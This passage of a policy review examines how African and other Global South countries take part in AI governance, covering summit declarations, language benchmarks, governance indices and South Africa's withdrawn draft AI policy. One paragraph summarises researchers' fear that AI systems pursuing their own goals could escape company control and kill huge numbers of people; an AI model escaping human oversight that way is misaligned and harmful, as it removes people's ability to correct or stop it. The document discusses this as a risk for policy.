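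He proposes that African countries, with the African Union's support, develop AI industries that can compete globally. That would take many years. In the meantime, he notes, governments can ban a foreign company as a last resort.

Van der Spuy's remedies, by contrast, are about who takes part in decisions and not about where companies are based.

### Why powerful AI matters to poorer countries

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries have more to fear from frontier risks than rich ones, though critics of the safety agenda sometimes treat these risks as mainly a rich-country concern. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years.

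They describe six dangers, most of which combine a powerful model with a local weakness. Many poorer countries compete in the world economy through cheap labour. If AI does the work for less, foreign companies can bring it home, first from call centres and IT services and later, with better robots, from factories. The poorer countries then lose export income, while most of the gains go to the countries that own the AI.

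Repression is another danger. A dictator needs police and soldiers, whose consciences may lead them to refuse to attack their own people. AI systems might be less likely to refuse, and they could also watch dissidents continuously and cheaply. Citizens of countries with weak courts and underfunded civil society groups would struggle to resist.

The authors also expect more destructive wars, and more effective manipulation in countries where, according to surveys, people trust AI more. They fear that models trained mostly on Western data and human feedback will push other cultures further aside. Finally, they think companies could lose control of AI systems that pursue their own goals, and that these systems might kill huge numbers of people or even everyone. The authors think this would be particularly unjust to countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits.

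They want governments to act while companies are still developing these systems, because domestic rules may come too late. People can get around a national ban with virtual private networks, and the data centres may be abroad. So they propose expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, national policies that cover its risks, and coalitions of countries that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. They say little about what such a coalition could offer or threaten. The joint negotiations that Segun and colleagues propose would give it at least some commercial bargaining power.

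Van der Spuy wrote on her older LSE page that digital development can expose people to "new, different, and global risks", but she was not writing about AI that escapes human control.

### China as supplier and rule-maker

None of the critics who discuss China treat it as an ally. Obia counts it as a dominant power alongside the United States and Europe, and notes that it is the largest foreign investor in Africa's digital technology. Effoduh and Mudeyi also treat it as dominant. They overstate its role when they say that texts such as the OECD principles and the EU AI Act come from "boardrooms in Brussels, Washington, and Beijing", because China had no vote on either. Their claim that the United States and China dominate AI development is better supported.

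Segun and colleagues see both the United States and China as threats to African sovereignty. They cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion Microsoft project in Kenya. They also mention reports, which the Chinese government denied, that China spied on the African Union's headquarters through surveillance cameras. Wiaterek and colleagues quote Smart Africa's head, Lacina Koné, who warned of growing technological dependence on "the United States and China".

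Abungu and colleagues exclude China from their definition of the Global South and expect China to share in most of the gains from AI. Yet the coalitions they propose would press Western governments but not China's, which is a strange omission. Orembo and Ahmed do not mention China.

African governments may find China useful and still worry about depending on it. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili (2025) describes how Huawei offers to help them achieve data sovereignty. They want local data centres so that they can rely less on the United States and Europe, and Huawei is eager to supply the centres. Jili calls the result "the Leasing of African Sovereignty" in the paper's subtitle. A data centre in Dakar keeps the data in Senegal, but if a foreign company runs the equipment, the government may only have changed which company it depends on.

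### Where the critics disagree

Their deepest disagreement is over whether to seek representation or ownership. Ahmed gives high priority to who takes part in the discussions, while Obia thinks African countries will have little influence until they have strong AI industries. The EU AI Act shows that lawmakers can shape AI without owning much of the industry, but most African countries lack the EU's market power.

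Ownership is also expensive, and laws alone won't produce it. Obia cites a count of at least 16 African countries that have passed data localisation laws, but there is barely any evidence that they enforce them. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* (2024), a policy brief from a Canadian think tank, warns against confusing localisation with sovereignty and prioritises keeping sensitive government data, such as electoral records, in the country. Starting there seems more realistic than trying to keep all data in the country.

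The dispute over model risk and deployment risk is partly about what a small African institute should do first. If a laboratory in London finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the finding also holds in Lagos, but a finding that the model gives safe medical advice in English is little evidence that its advice in Hausa is safe. An African institute would therefore add most by starting with local languages and uses, as Orembo suggests. The Zulu example shows that this work can uncover model risks as well. But testing can't settle whether companies should build more powerful systems, and Abungu and colleagues are right that African governments need a voice in that decision too.

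Orembo, Segun and colleagues, and Wiaterek and colleagues all want both to join global bodies and to build regional ones. They differ more over which institution should host the regional body. The African Union represents every government on the continent and already has an AI strategy. The Africa AI Council might move faster, but it is closer to the industry. Either way, the body's experts would sometimes have to criticise AI systems that member governments had bought.

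## Was the Global South absent, and does taking part change the rules?

Most of these critics assume that poorer countries had little part in writing the rules for AI. That was easier to show in 2020 than it is now. That year, the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich governments, and the think tank The Future Society reported on 214 initiatives in AI ethics, governance and social good from 38 countries and regions. Europe and North America accounted for 58% of the initiatives, according to *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024).

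### Who takes part now

The best recent count comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which a South African think tank compiles with one local researcher in each country. The second edition, published in July 2026, uses evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 73 of the 135 countries in the index have a national AI policy or equivalent. The researchers also counted how many topics, such as children's rights or labour protection, each country covers in its laws and policies. Since the first edition, there were 306 new cases of a country covering a topic, 203 of them in the Global South.

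Most of the recent growth is in poorer countries, but they started from very little. The average Global South country went from 2.5 topics to 4.7, while the average Global North country went from 8.2 to 11.1, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The South's rules are also softer, with 78% of its cases non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

These figures seem to conflict with a claim in *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an op-ed from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South. The op-ed gives no source. The claim may refer only to international frameworks, but if it refers to all frameworks, it looks out of date. Still, about 34 African countries had released no AI policy or roadmap as of October 2025, according to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa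 2025*.

African governments tend to have the most formal power in the international bodies that are themselves least powerful. Nearly every state in the world belongs to UNESCO, and each has one vote. Its members adopted the 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics while the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member. The UN's Global Dialogue is also open to every UN member. Neither the Recommendation nor the Dialogue can bind a company. The EU AI Act can, but African governments have no vote on it.

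African organisations have also had trouble getting their topics onto the Dialogue's agenda. In its written input, the Global Center on AI Governance asked for an explicit theme on structural inequality, including monopoly and unequal access to AI resources. The Dialogue's organisers chose four themes, and according to Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference*, none explicitly covers who gains economically from AI.

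In July 2026, 29 countries, including South Africa, Brazil and Russia, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, SAIIA reports. It is based in Shanghai, and the United States did not join. South Africa is a founding member, which it never was at the OECD, but it seems unlikely to outvote China in practice.

### Is it really a three-way contest?

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argue that much of the world is developing its own AI governance while commentators focus on the United States, China and the EU. They think the critics and the great powers share a mistaken view of this.

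The researchers collected 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024. The African Union produced 99 of them, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN 85, the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC 72 and the G20 71. The researchers used a language model for an initial sort by theme, then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and mapped the connections between them. All four forums shared ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality and climate.

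The forums disagree about methods. The African Union wants states to control data that their own networks generate or carry, while APEC wants data to cross borders freely to help trade. Turobov and colleagues call such policies "functionally equivalent", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose in different economies, which would make it less important whose rules are adopted.

APEC is a strange choice to represent the overlooked majority, because its members include the United States, China, Japan, Canada and Australia. In the study's summary, the global majority represents 62% of the world's GDP, but that figure is APEC's share and includes the two largest economies. The G20 includes all three supposed rivals, and its AI principles, which the study uses as an example, come from the OECD. That leaves the African Union and ASEAN, with 184 of the 327 documents, as the real test.

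The study also compares only what governments wrote. Turobov and colleagues conclude that four approaches to biased AI lead to the same safety outcome, but they didn't measure outcomes. According to the 2026 index, African governments had implemented only about 20% of their frameworks on AI ethics and sustainability.

The study is good evidence that African governments have their own AI agenda, but much weaker evidence that anybody outside Africa follows it.

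### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 is the best available test of whether the Global South's presence changes what summit declarations say, because it was the first in the series held there. The text did change from the Bletchley Declaration, which had concentrated on frontier safety. The New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the list of endorsers, has seven headings: skills, social access, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth.

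It does not contain the word "risk". It also omits "bias", "privacy" and "rights", all three of which the Bletchley text had covered. Critics such as Orembo wanted governments to give deployment risks more weight, but governments shifted their focus from the dangers of AI to access to it.

Better access is a real African priority, so this could still have been a good trade. But the declaration specifies no sum of money, amount of computing power or deadline, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. On the central promise of sharing AI resources, the governments "take note of" a charter, which is about the weakest way to acknowledge it.

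A side agreement, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, may be more useful, though it is also voluntary. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, the commitments are meant to produce more evidence on how people in the Global South use frontier AI and how to test its safety there. The Center thinks stronger implementation is essential.

African participation was also lower than one might expect at a summit that India billed as one for the Global South. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration, 12 are African, or 13%. The share was only slightly lower at Bletchley in England, a much smaller, invitation-only meeting, where Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were three of the 28 countries that signed, or 11%. All 27 EU members endorsed the New Delhi text, but only 22% of African states did. Neither Nigeria nor South Africa, which had chaired the G20 a few months earlier, is on the list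 of endorsers.

Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, was disappointed. Only two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nalwoga wrote that African civil society groups, academics and business leaders were "largely sidelined". Nalwoga's count of 11 African endorsers among 92 countries that attended is slightly off, though this makes little difference to the complaint. The official list has 12 African endorsers, the 92 includes the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and about 118 countries took part, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*.

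Nalwoga infers that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda didn't match African priorities. That might be true of Togo, which sent a minister but did not endorse the result. Many other countries may not have endorsed it because nobody senior went. Nalwoga also says that African countries lack the money to attend global policy meetings consistently. Rwanda, which had the staff to co-chair the working group on skills, endorsed the result.

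Research ICT Africa gives a more favourable account. Its researchers say wider participation helped move the summit's agenda towards development and the sharing of AI. They add that civil society and academics "still had limited influence" over the agenda and decisions. These statements are a bit hard to reconcile. If outsiders had little influence over the agenda, someone else probably moved it, most likely the Indian government, which chose the themes. Hosting a summit seems to matter much more than attending one, and no African country has yet hosted one in this series.

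Research ICT Africa suggests that organisers should record what participants propose and show how it affected the outcome. This would take few resources and would let people check claims about influence that are currently very hard to check. It is also more specific than what van der Spuy asked for in her own writing on participation.

### How well AI works in African languages

Africans are underrepresented among the people who design and test AI. This matters more because AI doesn't work equally well everywhere, although the gap in performance varies a lot by language and task.

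The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares how several models perform in English and in African languages, using AfroBench-Lite. This is a shorter version of AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks. According to *AfriqueLLM* (2026), the short version originally covered 14 languages and has seven tasks: mathematics, general knowledge, logical inference, reading comprehension, translation, identifying what a user wants, and sorting texts by topic.

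Every model did better in English than it did on average across the African languages. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 did relatively well in both. When Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic, its results in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic were comparable to those in English. Translation into African languages was noticeably harder, since the model has to write the language as well as understand it. The researchers think the gap is probably due to the models being trained on far more English.

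This evidence is limited because sorting news stories by topic is not a safety test, and because Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 are old models by now (Google released Gemini 4 in October 2026). Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

However, the benchmark probably makes the situation look better than it is. Africans speak around 2,000 languages, and researchers can only test the ones that have a dataset. Those languages probably also have the most training data.

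The problem extends beyond language. Anthony and colleagues describe the Tanzanian government's plan to use AI to decide which roads to repair first. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads, so existing systems, trained on images of smooth roads in the United States and Europe, didn't work well enough. The government and a group of scientists had to label a new set of Tanzanian images by hand and train a system from scratch.

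That is evidence for the critics, but it is also fairly encouraging, because the people affected could fix the problem without taking part in any summit. The *AfriqueLLM* researchers are trying something similar with language, by giving open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba further training on African-language data. They can't make the original developers collect better data, though, and most governments haven't tried to. In the 2026 index, 52 countries had government projects on local-language technology, but few required developers to use diverse datasets or adapt their systems.

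### The 26.8% figure

A sceptic could answer that African governments would have more influence if they did more at home. The figure cited most often here is from Segun and colleagues, who report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

The percentage represents 11 of 41 African states and comes from the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries. Seven of the paper's authors work at the think tank that makes the index, so they were citing their own organisation's data. Africa had the lowest average score of any region in this area.

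The test was easy to pass. A country counted if the researchers found evidence of government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state actors, so a project by a single charity could be enough. They found all three only in Kenya, where part of the evidence was a digital plan that called for a future AI plan.

The figure is also old. According to Open Data Kosovo's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), the researchers gathered their data between November 2021 and 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The 26.8% therefore can't show how African governments responded to the summits or describe the situation in 2026.

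More recent evidence points the same way, though. African countries average 22 out of 100 in the 2026 index, the lowest of any region, compared with about 35 worldwide. Only 21% of the African cases are legally enforceable. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reviewed speeches, press releases and national strategies and concluded that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. Similarly, the Bennett School's data show 66 mentions of digital transformation in the African Union's documents and 19 of AI risks.

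This looks more like a choice than exclusion. Iluobe and Selvan connect it to the pressure to catch up economically, which is understandable, but it means that some of the neglect of African safety concerns starts with African governments.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

The most embarrassing example comes from South Africa, whose government began work on an AI policy in 2020. The cabinet approved a draft in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. According to SAIIA, the 86-page document proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, and much of its substance was sound.

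Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that some of the academic journals in the reference list did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were fabricated. SAIIA says that the department had used generative AI to draft the policy and failed to check the results. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The department suspended two officials while it investigated, according to Polity (2026). The formal notice of withdrawal (text in ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026) came out only on 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments.

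The minister appointed seven experts to repair it. Malisa-van der Walt objects in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that a closed group of seven can't restore public trust, however good its members are, and wants outsiders involved throughout the drafting. Van der Spuy made much the same argument about digital ID. South Africa is not unusual, since only 36 of the 135 countries in the 2026 index have a working mechanism for civil society to take part in AI governance.

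The timetable has also slipped. Malatsi first planned to send a new draft to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. In July the government decided to issue general guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, as van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. As of late October, the draft was due to reach the cabinet by March 2027 and public comment would begin only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

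Members of parliament have seen no more of it than the public has. In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. South Africa used its G20 presidency to argue that developing countries should help write the world's AI rules, but it is ending 2026 without a published draft of its own AI policy.

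### Is weak capacity a result of unequal resources?

The critics reply that governments can't build capacity without money, computers and staff. Segun and colleagues cite estimates that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and 2% of its data centres. Without more computing power, even an African safety institute with excellent staff would struggle to test frontier models.

Buying the computers isn't enough either, because they need electricity. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity, according to SAIIA. Skilled people are also scarce, and Anthony and colleagues point out that many leave for better-paid or more stable jobs abroad. Researchers at Research ICT Africa's conference warned that African governments increasingly expect data protection authorities to police AI on top of their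 existing work.

This reply is convincing for model testing but less so for South Africa's draft. Somebody could have checked the 67 references online in a day or two, and briefing a parliamentary committee doesn't require powerful computers. This kind of carelessness also happens in richer countries. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government after outsiders found invented references in one of its reports.

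The 2026 index also suggests that money explains only part of the difference between countries. Brazil scores 63, well above the United States at 53. Nigeria scores 45.9, just ahead of New Zealand at 45.8 and a little above Singapore and China. Governments don't need a data centre to pass a law, publish a list of the algorithms they use or give people a way to appeal. The index rewards commitments to human rights, not technical strength, so Nigeria's score doesn't mean it could test a frontier model as well as Singapore could. High scores don't guarantee good behaviour either, since the researchers documented uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk in Kenya and Ghana, two of Africa's four highest scorers.
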